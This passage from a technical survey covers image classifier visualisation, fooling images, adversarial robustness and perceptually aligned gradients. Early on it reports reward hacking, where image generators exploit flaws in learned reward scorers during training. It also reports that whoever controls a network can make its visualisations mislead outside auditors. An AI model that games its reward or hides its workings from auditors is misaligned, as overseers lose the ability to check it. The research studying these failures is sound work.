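| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS was hardly better than chance, and the object detector usually gave both images the same score. Neither does much to steer a generator toward drawing the right number of limbs. The scorers' training may never have required them to count limbs.

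The last row shows the researchers' remedy. They used about 200 labelled examples to automatically refine the prompt for asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic errors. When they added the model's score to HPS during training, realism on a separate benchmark, WISE, rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Realism had been 0.36 before this training, so even HPS alone had improved it by this measure, although reward hacking also introduced new errors.

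Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly, because a search can exploit weaknesses that its scorers share. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against three networks at once are a similar case. Hong and colleagues found that generators exploited the reward even under reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores, although some researchers had suspected that this happens mainly when generators have access to the reward's gradients. Evolution had likewise fooled AlexNet without gradients.

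Another common remedy is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. The training then maximises

$$\mathbb E[R(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the reward, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original generator's distribution over images and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original one. The best possible solution is

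$$p(x)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Its score is $\nabla\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla R(x)$, the same form as classifier guidance with a scale of $1/\beta$. The original generator is the image prior. Without the penalty, training can weaken this prior, whereas classifier guidance leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged. This may partly explain why Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the scale to 10 without visible signs that the images were fooling the classifier.

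*GARDO* (2025) points out that the penalty slows learning by keeping the generator close to the original, which is itself imperfect. In its example, a generator rewarded for text that software could read learned to exploit this reward in ways that lowered image quality.

Two studies propose changing the reward during denoising. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking in diffusion models to applying the same reward at every step, and lists repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns among the effects. This can't be the only cause, since reward hacking also occurs in Janus-Pro, which has no denoising steps. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards for exploration at intermediate steps and reports less hacking, but supports this with example images. It describes the general problem as unresolved.

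## Whether the image shows the classifier or the prior

You can't tell from a picture alone whether its structure came from the classifier or the image prior. A strong prior may add legs that the classifier didn't require, while a picture made with a weak prior may lack legs even though the classifier responds to them.

The earlier example with jaguars, lions and leopard-print sofas shows how the same picture can arise in two ways. Suppose a search has already produced spots, and we compare versions of the image with and without legs. By Bayes' rule, adding legs changes $\log p(x\mid\text{jaguar})$ by the sum of the changes in $\log p(x)$ and $\log p(\text{jaguar}\mid x)$. The table gives these changes for a perfect prior and a perfect classifier.

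| Rival classes | Effect through the prior | Effect through the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lions | 4.595 | 0 | 4.595 |
| Lions and sofas | 0.020 | 4.575 | 4.595 |

In both cases, the total makes the version with legs 99 times as likely. This preference comes entirely from the prior when lions are the only alternative, but almost entirely from the classifier when sofas are added.

To separate the two influences, researchers can keep the prior fixed and change the classifier, or keep the classifier fixed and change the prior.

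### Classifiers trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues did the first of these with DGN-AM, their search through the codes of a generator network. They trained three new classifiers with the CaffeNet architecture, each with 2,000 classes. Half were the usual ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered versions of the photographs. They cut each photograph into quarters and rejoined them in random order for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third.

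They then used the same generator to make pictures for both halves. The pictures for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects in natural colours. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the classifier.

Each comparison used the same generator and classifier and changed only the target class, so the alterations must have come from what the classifier had learned about that class. The result also shows that the generator doesn't turn everything into a plausible photograph, since it could draw an object with its quarters in the wrong places.

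However, the experiment's unusual training task encouraged the classifiers to learn these properties. Each network had to tell an ordinary table lamp from a cut-up one, which made layout a discriminative cue, just as legs became one when sofas were added to the jaguars and lions. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no cut-up lamps among its classes. The control therefore supports the claim that the generator can reproduce what a classifier has learned about layout more strongly than the claim that an ordinary classifier has learned much about it.

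The alterations also affected the whole image. If a classifier gives the same score to a bird with three toes and one with four, the number of toes in the image can come from the generator alone. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that the structure, colours and sharpness are "not exclusively produced by the prior", and the evidence supports this claim.

They also found that, for hidden units in the same classifier, the generator's pictures often showed the same features as pictures made with a prior that combined total variation and a starting image averaged from photographs. Features that appear with both priors are more likely to come from the classifier, although both priors used information from photographs. A learned prior can also hide structure, as in the generator's poor drawings of faces.

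### Whole dogs and patches of fur

Nguyen and colleagues said that DGN-AM generates patches of fur because few training photographs show a whole dog. The table gives the share of standard views for each of the ten classes they report.

| Class usually drawn without a standard view | Standard photographs | Class often drawn in a standard view | Standard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
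| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The pattern is clear for most classes, but the cup and the joystick have almost the same share and fall on opposite sides, so something besides the share must affect the pictures.

To test the explanation, the researchers split each class on the left in two, one for the standard views and one for all the other photographs. They used data augmentation, which makes varied copies of photographs, to bring each new class up to about 1,300 images, then trained a classifier on the resulting 1,005 classes.

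The generator now drew a whole school bus with wheels and windows, a standing terrier, and a standing tabby seen from the front. The pictures for classes without standard views looked much the same as before. The generator could therefore have drawn a whole terrier all along, but the search with the earlier classifier had not found one.

The earlier classifier may still have learned something about a terrier's legs. Its terrier class covered many kinds of photograph, and a close-up of fur may have scored higher than a standing dog. The split also changed the task, as the altered photographs had. The new classifier had to tell whole terriers from other views of terriers, so a visible whole body became a discriminative cue. The test can't separate this effect from the effect of using a more uniform set of photographs. Two per cent of a class is also only about 26 photographs, so the new school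 bus class contained many versions of very few pictures.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) handled classes whose images vary without retraining the classifier. They sorted a class's training photographs into ten groups according to the network's internal features. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started a search from the averaged image.

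The pictures for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier's desk and a shopfront, so a single picture of a class can leave out most of what its unit responds to. Some of the rows of produce scored higher as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store".

Nguyen and colleagues see the improved structure as evidence that classifiers learn more about typical images than they need to tell classes apart. But some of that structure may come from the starting image, as it may in other searches that start from averaged photographs.

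### Attractive pictures and accurate ones

A clear picture may not be a good guide to the classifier. In DGN-AM, recognisability did not correlate with activation, and Nguyen and colleagues picked the search settings by eye. Judging by eye is reasonable if the goal is a picture that people can interpret, but it selects for images that look like photographs, which the generator is already biased towards.

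Picture quality depends partly on the classifier. Two versions of CaffeNet, trained on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet, memorised their training images and reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new ones, compared with 57.4% for the network trained on the full dataset. The same generator produced recognisable but worse pictures for these two networks.

The relationship did not hold for individual classes. Pictures were as clear for the classes with the lowest accuracy as for those with the highest, apparently because the network confused near-duplicates such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A clear picture of sunglasses therefore doesn't show that the network can tell the two classes apart.

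It is also hard to tell whether a unit responds to an object's surroundings. Many photographs of lawn mowers include grass, so a photograph that activates the "lawn mower" unit doesn't show whether the unit responds to the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a synthetic picture is better evidence that the unit responds to it. This argument works best with a prior that contains no information about lawns. A generator trained on photographs may add grass because it usually surrounds lawn mowers.

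### Can people use the pictures?

Another way to evaluate visualisations is to test whether they help people predict a network's responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet with the Distill article's visualisation method, which uses hand-designed priors. The targets were feature maps inside the network, each recording one feature's response across the image.

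In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a feature map strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images or photographs. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs (guessing would give 50%). Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. Correct answers also took about 3.7 seconds less with photographs than with synthetic images.

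In the second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating image for reference, the scores fell to about 64% and 73%. People familiar with such networks did no better than people who weren't, and choosing feature maps that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

The test might seem to favor photographs unfairly because participants had to make predictions about photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain responses to natural images. The test used photographs from opposite extremes of each feature map's range, so even 82% may overstate how well people could predict more typical responses.

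Synthetic images might have an advantage in a different task. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs leave it unclear which of the two a unit responds to, while an optimised image could isolate the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this idea with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each of two copies. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

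Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% with none. Their accuracy was between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible would have been right 63% of the time. The reference images evidently helped a little, but the study found no advantage in isolating features by optimisation. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants, so inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores.

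These results extend beyond GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where they tested both. Synthetic images tended to be less helpful for more accurate networks. The visualisation method may be partly responsible, because its developers designed it around GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted only its most important settings for each network.

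All three studies used hand-designed priors and mostly visualised hidden units rather than classes. They support showing photographs next to visualisations, but they don't test whether a generator's images of table lamps and birds accurately represent their classes. People may also misread a picture even when it does show what a unit responds to.

### Photographs and visualisations inside the network

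A visualisation and a photograph can both get a high class score for different reasons. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compares the activations each produces in the layers of GoogLeNet that come before the score. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units in those layers as the photographs do.

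The researchers measured this layer by layer with a rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most strongly. They rescaled the result so that 1 was the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

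The mismatch extended beyond the earliest layers into layers that respond to parts of objects. Differences in the earliest layers alone would matter little, since those layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and a drawing can show a cat even if its edges are unnatural. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues tested only the Distill method. A learned prior might do better, but that result would be hard to interpret. A generator that drew a realistic cat for any class even loosely related to cats would probably score well, because its pictures would resemble photographs whether or not the classifier had determined their details. Geirhos and colleagues describe the comparison as a necessary but not sufficient test.

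A classifier may represent even realistic generated images differently from photographs. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, tested this in a scene-recognition network. They paired 793 photographs with images that diffusion models had generated either from a list of the objects in the photograph or from both the list and the photograph. They then compared how a layer of 64 units responded to the photographs and the generated images.

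The number of active units was the same in about half the pairs. In the rest, the photograph activated more units 60% of the time when the diffusion model had only the list, and 68% of the time when it also had the photograph. The study also reports that, among units that had responded strongly to the photograph, up to 96% of responses were stronger for the photograph. That figure is less informative, because a unit chosen for its strong response to one image will usually respond less to almost any other. The differences are modest and come from a single small layer, but they suggest that a classifier won't necessarily process an image like a photograph just because a diffusion prior makes it look real.

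### What a maximum leaves open

A function's highest point is generally little help in predicting the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this observation in a set of theorems. They assume an ideal visualisation method that finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations and gives both values. They then ask how well someone could use this information to predict the activation for any other image.

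Without further information, the safest guess is halfway between the minimum and maximum activations, which is wrong by at most half the range. The theorems show that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme images guarantees a smaller error. For any network, there is another with the same two extreme images whose activation on some input differs from the prediction by at least half the range.

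A function of one number, $x$, illustrates why. Suppose the activation is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, and never falls in between. It could stay close to 0 until just before $x=1$, or rise close to 1 almost immediately. Both functions have the same extremes, but at $x=0.5$ one is near 0 and the other near 1. The extremes therefore don't determine the values between them, even if the function never falls. Geirhos and colleagues found full guarantees only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight-line function of one input.

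These are worst-case results. The networks researchers study are trained in a particular way and may behave more predictably than the theorems allow. Researchers also usually look at several pictures, as well as photographs. But the theorems rule out a general guarantee, however good the image prior becomes.

A high score for a picture of a jaguar with legs therefore doesn't show how much the legs contributed to the score. To find out, a researcher would have to compare it with the score for a version without legs, ideally using edited photographs so that the prior doesn't affect the images.

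Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on these visualisations, and recommend using them to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them.

An experiment in the DGN-AM study is an example of such exploration. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised videos for a network that recognises human activities and noticed that the transitions between frames were not smooth, which suggested that the network ignored frame order. The evidence for this came from a real video, whose classification hardly changed when they shuffled its frames. *Probing the Probes* likewise checks synthetic images for concepts such as "boat" and "horse" against real examples. It finds exaggerated but related features in the synthetic images, and similar patterns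 in the real ones.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising a score

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a reliable method would have to impose more structure on the networks or depart radically from activation maximisation. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) take the second approach in *VITAL*. They also object that a generative prior makes it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study.

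VITAL compares the values that the picture and real photographs produce inside the network. To visualize a class, it uses randomly chosen photographs of that class. Each channel in a layer produces a value at every position in the image. VITAL sorts each channel's values for the picture and for the photographs, then changes the picture to reduce the squared differences between values of the same rank.

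This directly discourages repetition. Suppose a channel responds to fox ears at two positions in a typical photograph and at twenty in the generated picture. After sorting, eighteen of the picture's high values are paired with low values from the photographs, and the search has to reduce them. Without this matching, a search that maximises the fox logit may keep all twenty.

Görgün and colleagues report clearer pictures than earlier methods produced, including for vision transformers, and tested them in a user study and with automatic measures. But the photographs now act as a class-specific prior. If most photographs of jaguars show legs and the network's layers respond to them, VITAL will favour legs even if they have no effect on the jaguar score. To reduce this problem, especially for hidden units, the method can weight each feature by its estimated contribution to the target unit's response.

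Sorting also discards the positions of the values, so within a single channel, two ears in opposite corners match the photographs as well as two ears on one head. Deeper layers may prevent some of these errors because each unit in them covers more of the image. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the methods they compared it with, still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

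## Recognisable images from adversarially trained classifiers

Every method described so far that produced recognisable pictures used a smoothness penalty, a generator or matching photographs in addition to the classifier. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) instead trained the classifier to resist adversarial changes. They then produced recognisable pictures by following its gradient alone.

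### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The program first solves the inner problem by holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels to increase the loss, pulling the image back whenever it moves further than $\epsilon$ from the original. It then updates the weights using the altered image and the original label. For ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues used seven inner steps and set $\epsilon$ to a Euclidean distance of 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two levels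 in an 8-bit image.

To see what this does to faint cues, suppose a classifier separates two classes using two patterns, each measured as an average over 10,000 pixel values. The strong pattern, a broad area of light or dark, averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The faint pattern, a fine checkerboard, averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The table gives the classifier's accuracy using each pattern alone, before and after an adversary shifts every pixel value by up to 0.02.

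| Pattern | Accuracy | Accuracy after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Faint | 99.99997% | 0.00003% |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way learns to rely on the checkerboard because the pattern almost always indicates the correct class. It has to stop relying on the pattern under adversarial training, since the adversary can reverse it in nearly every image.

The limit on $\delta$ applies equally to all frequencies, but photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Differences between classes in fine detail therefore tend to be faint enough for the adversary to reverse, although a sharp, high-contrast edge can be too strong.

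### Drawing with a robust classifier

To draw a class, Santurkar and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 trained in this way:

1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to reduced versions of the class's photographs, and draw a blurry random image from it as the seed.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the chosen label with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step of size 1 that lowers the loss.
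4. If the image is now more than 40 from the seed, pull it back to that distance. Return to step 2, for 60 steps in all.

This search has weights $(0,1,0)$ in the three-part update, the same setting that produces fooling images with an ordinary classifier. Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly selected results, and many were recognisable.

The seeds contain some information about the class, such as its usual colours and rough layout, so part of the structure may come from them. They can't account for all of it, because in another experiment the search started from photographs of other classes, and the classifier's gradient still turned them into images resembling the target.

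In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) also started from unrelated photographs and from noise, and altered them to maximise the activation of individual units in the last layer before the class scores, without regularisation. In a robust network, each unit produced the same recognisable concept from different starting points. In an ordinary network, the images often still resembled the starting point or contained abstract patterns.

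They also changed one photograph until its features in that layer matched those of a second photograph. An ordinary network's features became nearly identical while the picture still looked like the first photograph. With a robust network, the picture came to resemble the second, even when the second showed a class missing from the training set. The robust network's features didn't match closely until the image had changed by much more than the $\epsilon$ used in training, so the training affects the network well beyond the small neighbourhoods it covers.

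Engstrom and colleagues call robustness a prior on the features a network learns. Unlike an image prior, it acts during training and changes the class term of the search.

Santurkar and colleagues used the same gradients for several other tasks. To fill in a missing square, they maximised the score of the correct class while penalising changes to the rest of the photograph. They also turned horses into zebras and rough sketches into more realistic animals, and sharpened small images. The sharpened images scored only slightly better than ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of error (21.53 decibels against 21.30, where higher is better), but they looked much sharper.

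### Scores against other generators

For ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures had a higher Inception score than those of BigGAN, then the leading generator. WGAN-GP is an earlier GAN.

| Images | Inception score, ImageNet | Inception score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |

The other standard measure, FID, gave the opposite ranking. On ImageNet it was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN, so BigGAN's images as a group were much closer to photographs. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the robust classifier's images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers. The Inception network may therefore label them with more confidence than their realism warrants. The comparison is also rougher because the images differed in size.

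### Predictive patterns that people can't see

The checkerboard in the earlier example was invented, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs contain many patterns like it. They define a feature as any function $f(x)$ of the image, scaled to have a mean of zero. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb E[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

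and robustly useful if this average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst small change to every image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails the second test.

Their key experiment trained a network on labels that looked wrong:

1. Take a photograph, of a dog for example, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
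3. Save the altered photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the pictures in the training set look mislabelled. The new network trained on them still reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Ordinary training gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

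The alterations might add a trace of visible cat to each image. A second version of the experiment addresses this by choosing the new label according to a fixed rule, so that every dog is relabelled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like would label real dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes, so the network must have learned something from the alterations that also predicts the labels of real photographs.

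A picture that looks like static may therefore contain evidence that people can't see but that predicts "jaguar" in photographs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that image priors hide such features when they make visualisations easier to interpret. On this view, the unrecognisable picture could show what the classifier uses more accurately than the recognisable one.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that for fooling images. It used photographs with changes too small to notice, while a fooling image can contain a faint pattern amplified far beyond anything in the training set, so the classifier is extrapolating.

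Not all adversarial changes exploit useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could not learn to classify, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, or blind spots specific to one set of weights. The near-blank dot images, which almost never transferred to another model, look more like bugs than the CPPN images do.

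*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This would be consistent with the results of BagNets, which classified photographs well from small patches.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Researchers call the gradients of robust classifiers *perceptually aligned*, because following them changes an image in ways that make sense to people. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more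 robust. An explanation of the link between aligned gradients and robustness therefore has to cover more than adversarial training.

Ilyas and colleagues offer one based on two normally distributed classes. The best classifier weights each cue by its mean divided by its variance. Robust training acts as if every variance $\sigma^2$ were larger:

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

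Here $\lambda$ falls as the adversary gets stronger. In the earlier example, the ordinary classifier gives the broad pattern a weight of 13 and the checkerboard a weight of 2,500, so its gradient is almost entirely checkerboard. With $\lambda=100$, the weights become 7.5 and 0.98, and the angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class centres falls from 88 degrees to about 5.5.

This shows how suppressing faint cues can turn a gradient towards visible differences between classes. But the gradient in this model points the same way for every image, whereas a robust network's gradient has to vary with the image to put stripes in the right places on a particular horse.

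### The density implied by the logits

A second explanation comes from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). Training on labels determines only the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit could therefore make the gradient of a single logit look like anything, and ask why that gradient has any recognisable structure.

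Their answer treats the classifier as a generative model in disguise. If we read each logit as an unnormalised log-density,

$$p(x,y=c)=\frac{\exp(l_c(x))}{Z}$$

then Bayes' rule gives back the ordinary softmax. The constant $Z$ doesn't depend on the image, so

$$\nabla_x\, l_c(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y=c)$$

Maximising a logit then amounts to climbing an implied density of images in that class. Choosing $g$ changes the implied $p(x)$, which softmax leaves free. If training happens to bring this density close to that of real photographs, the logit already contains an image prior. (Joint energy-based models train the implied density deliberately.)

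Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They trained one network with score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density to data and brought the network's implied density closer to that of the photographs. They trained a second with "anti-score-matching", which pushed the density away, and a third with only a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by gradient ascent on the logits and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

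| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

Anti-score-matching made the generated images far worse while lowering accuracy by only about three points, which is good evidence that the implied density matters. But Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised to find that the gradient penalty beat score matching, even though it is not designed to change the density. None of the images were realistic, and the ordinary network's implied density was higher for noisy photographs than for clean ones. Srinivas and Fleuret only conjectured that adversarial training works in the same way.

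This explanation also doesn't work for the pictures by Santurkar and colleagues, because their search followed the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient doesn't depend on $g$. The part of the density that softmax leaves free can't have made those pictures recognisable, so adversarial training must have changed $p(y\mid x)$ itself. The free part may still help when a search uses logits. Kaur and colleagues found that maximising the logit gave more convincing pictures than minimising the cross-entropy.

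### Directions that lead away from photographs

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the idea that photographs lie on or near a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. At any photograph, the gradient has a part along the surface, towards other plausible images, and a part that points off it. The two are at right angles, so a penalty on the gradient's size splits neatly:

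$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=\lVert\nabla^{\text{on}} f\rVert^2+\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}} f\rVert^2$$

The classifier needs the part of the gradient that lies along the surface of natural images to tell photographs apart. It can shrink the part that points off the surface with little effect on its accuracy, because no training images lie there. A moderate penalty should therefore leave a gradient that points mostly towards plausible images.

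Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training and used an autoencoder to estimate the surface. As they strengthened the training, the networks became less sensitive to changes that led off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. Even stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy dropped steeply.

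Srinivas and colleagues also compared the gradients with the score from a diffusion model, using a measure of how similar two images look to people. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. This explanation fits the evidence best, because it covers different training methods and accounts for the decline. However, they have no rigorous argument that robust training must behave this way. The diffusion score is also only a stand-in for the gradient of a perfect classifier, since by Bayes' rule the two differ by $\nabla\log p(x)$.

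The manifold explanation also does not fully fit the relabelling experiment. If robust training removed only sensitivity to directions in which photographs do not vary, it would not reduce accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of the patterns it discourages predict the labels of real photographs. Robust training probably removes both kinds of sensitivity, and the balance depends on how strong the training is.

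Even a perfectly aligned gradient may not show a whole animal. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the gradient of the best possible classifier involves only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. If the classifier separates jaguars from lions, its gradient would show realistic spots but not legs. In a test on handwritten digits with an uninformative letter "A" added to each image, both an ordinary and a robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust one.

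### What robustness costs

The pictures by Kaur and colleagues often lacked overall coherence, and one of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. The search tended to scatter features of the class across the image when the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and to produce a single object when it was 1.0. This is probably because heavy noise hides small parts, so the classifier can rely only on large shapes. But more noise also makes the classifier less accurate.

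The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used was only 45% accurate. AlexNet is more accurate, but its unaided gradients produce far worse pictures. The loss of accuracy from adversarial training can be smaller if the adversary is weaker. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained against smaller changes to the input and keeps a high accuracy while still having structured gradients.

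The type of change also matters. Santurkar and colleagues limited the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image. When they instead limited the largest change to any single pixel value, a classifier trained on horses and zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses no longer worked properly. Adversarial training discourages classifiers from relying on faint cues, but not on strong, visible shortcuts such as blue sky, which a small change can't remove.

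Robust classifiers remain useful as components of other systems. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses their features to measure the distance between two images when searching for a realistic counterfactual. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains the classifier that guides its generator, partly because Srinivas and Fleuret had shown how little ordinary training constrains gradients.

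### Confidence on noise

A robust classifier can be used to generate recognisable images and still classify meaningless ones with high confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most trained to be robust. They started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient of the chosen class's log-probability until the network gave that class a probability above 90%.

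For most networks and classes, the result still looked like noise. In the examples shown from four networks, only the two most robust produced anything recognisable. The most robust, which resisted attack on 71% of test images, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, and the next produced a dog and a horse. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing that people could identify. Robust networks usually assign only 60% to 70% confidence to test photographs that they classify correctly, so the images that looked like noise received higher confidence than typical photographs.

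Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions, out of a possible 3,072, the images that a network confidently assigns to a class vary in. They found about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. They conclude that a network would classify vastly more images as cats than a person would, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

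The estimate depends partly on the method, though. A tiny change to the input is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so its samples stay nearly identical to the random noise they started from, which varies in every direction. The estimate clearly correlates with robustness across the 18 networks, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

These results seem to conflict with the recognisable pictures from 2019. The different starting images may explain some of the difference, but Engstrom and colleagues also got recognisable features from noise. Stopping at 90% probably matters too, since a longer search might have produced something recognisable. The networks were also trained on different images and to resist different types of change.

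On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues again found that confident images varied in fewer directions when a network was more robust. Samples from the classes with the fewest estimated directions began to show recognisable textures and parts of objects.

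## Whether generative classifiers are harder to fool

Even the most robust of these classifiers outputs only the probability of each label, so it cannot indicate that an image is implausible. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of $p(x,y)$ might be harder to fool, because summing over all labels gives $p(x)$, and the system could discount its label when $p(x)$ is low. They also noted that if a security camera accepts a meaningless pattern as a face, an intruder could use such a pattern without bystanders noticing anything wrong.

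Generative models can now handle ordinary photographs, so researchers can test parts of this prediction. The results depend on whether they use the model to choose a label or to reject an image.

### Choosing a label and rejecting an image

A generative classifier models $p(x\mid y)$ for each class and uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. If all classes are equally common, it picks the class with the highest $p(x\mid y)$. This choice depends only on how the classes compare, so it doesn't protect against images that are improbable under all of them.

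In the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, the logit $2x$ came from applying Bayes' rule to the exact densities. A perfect generative classifier would therefore compute the same logit and be almost certain at $x=10$. When choosing between jaguars and lions, it would also give a spotted image without legs the same 97.9% probability of "jaguar" as one with legs.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, show that a good generative classifier can even be a terrible generator. Suppose we mix each class's density with the same unrelated distribution:

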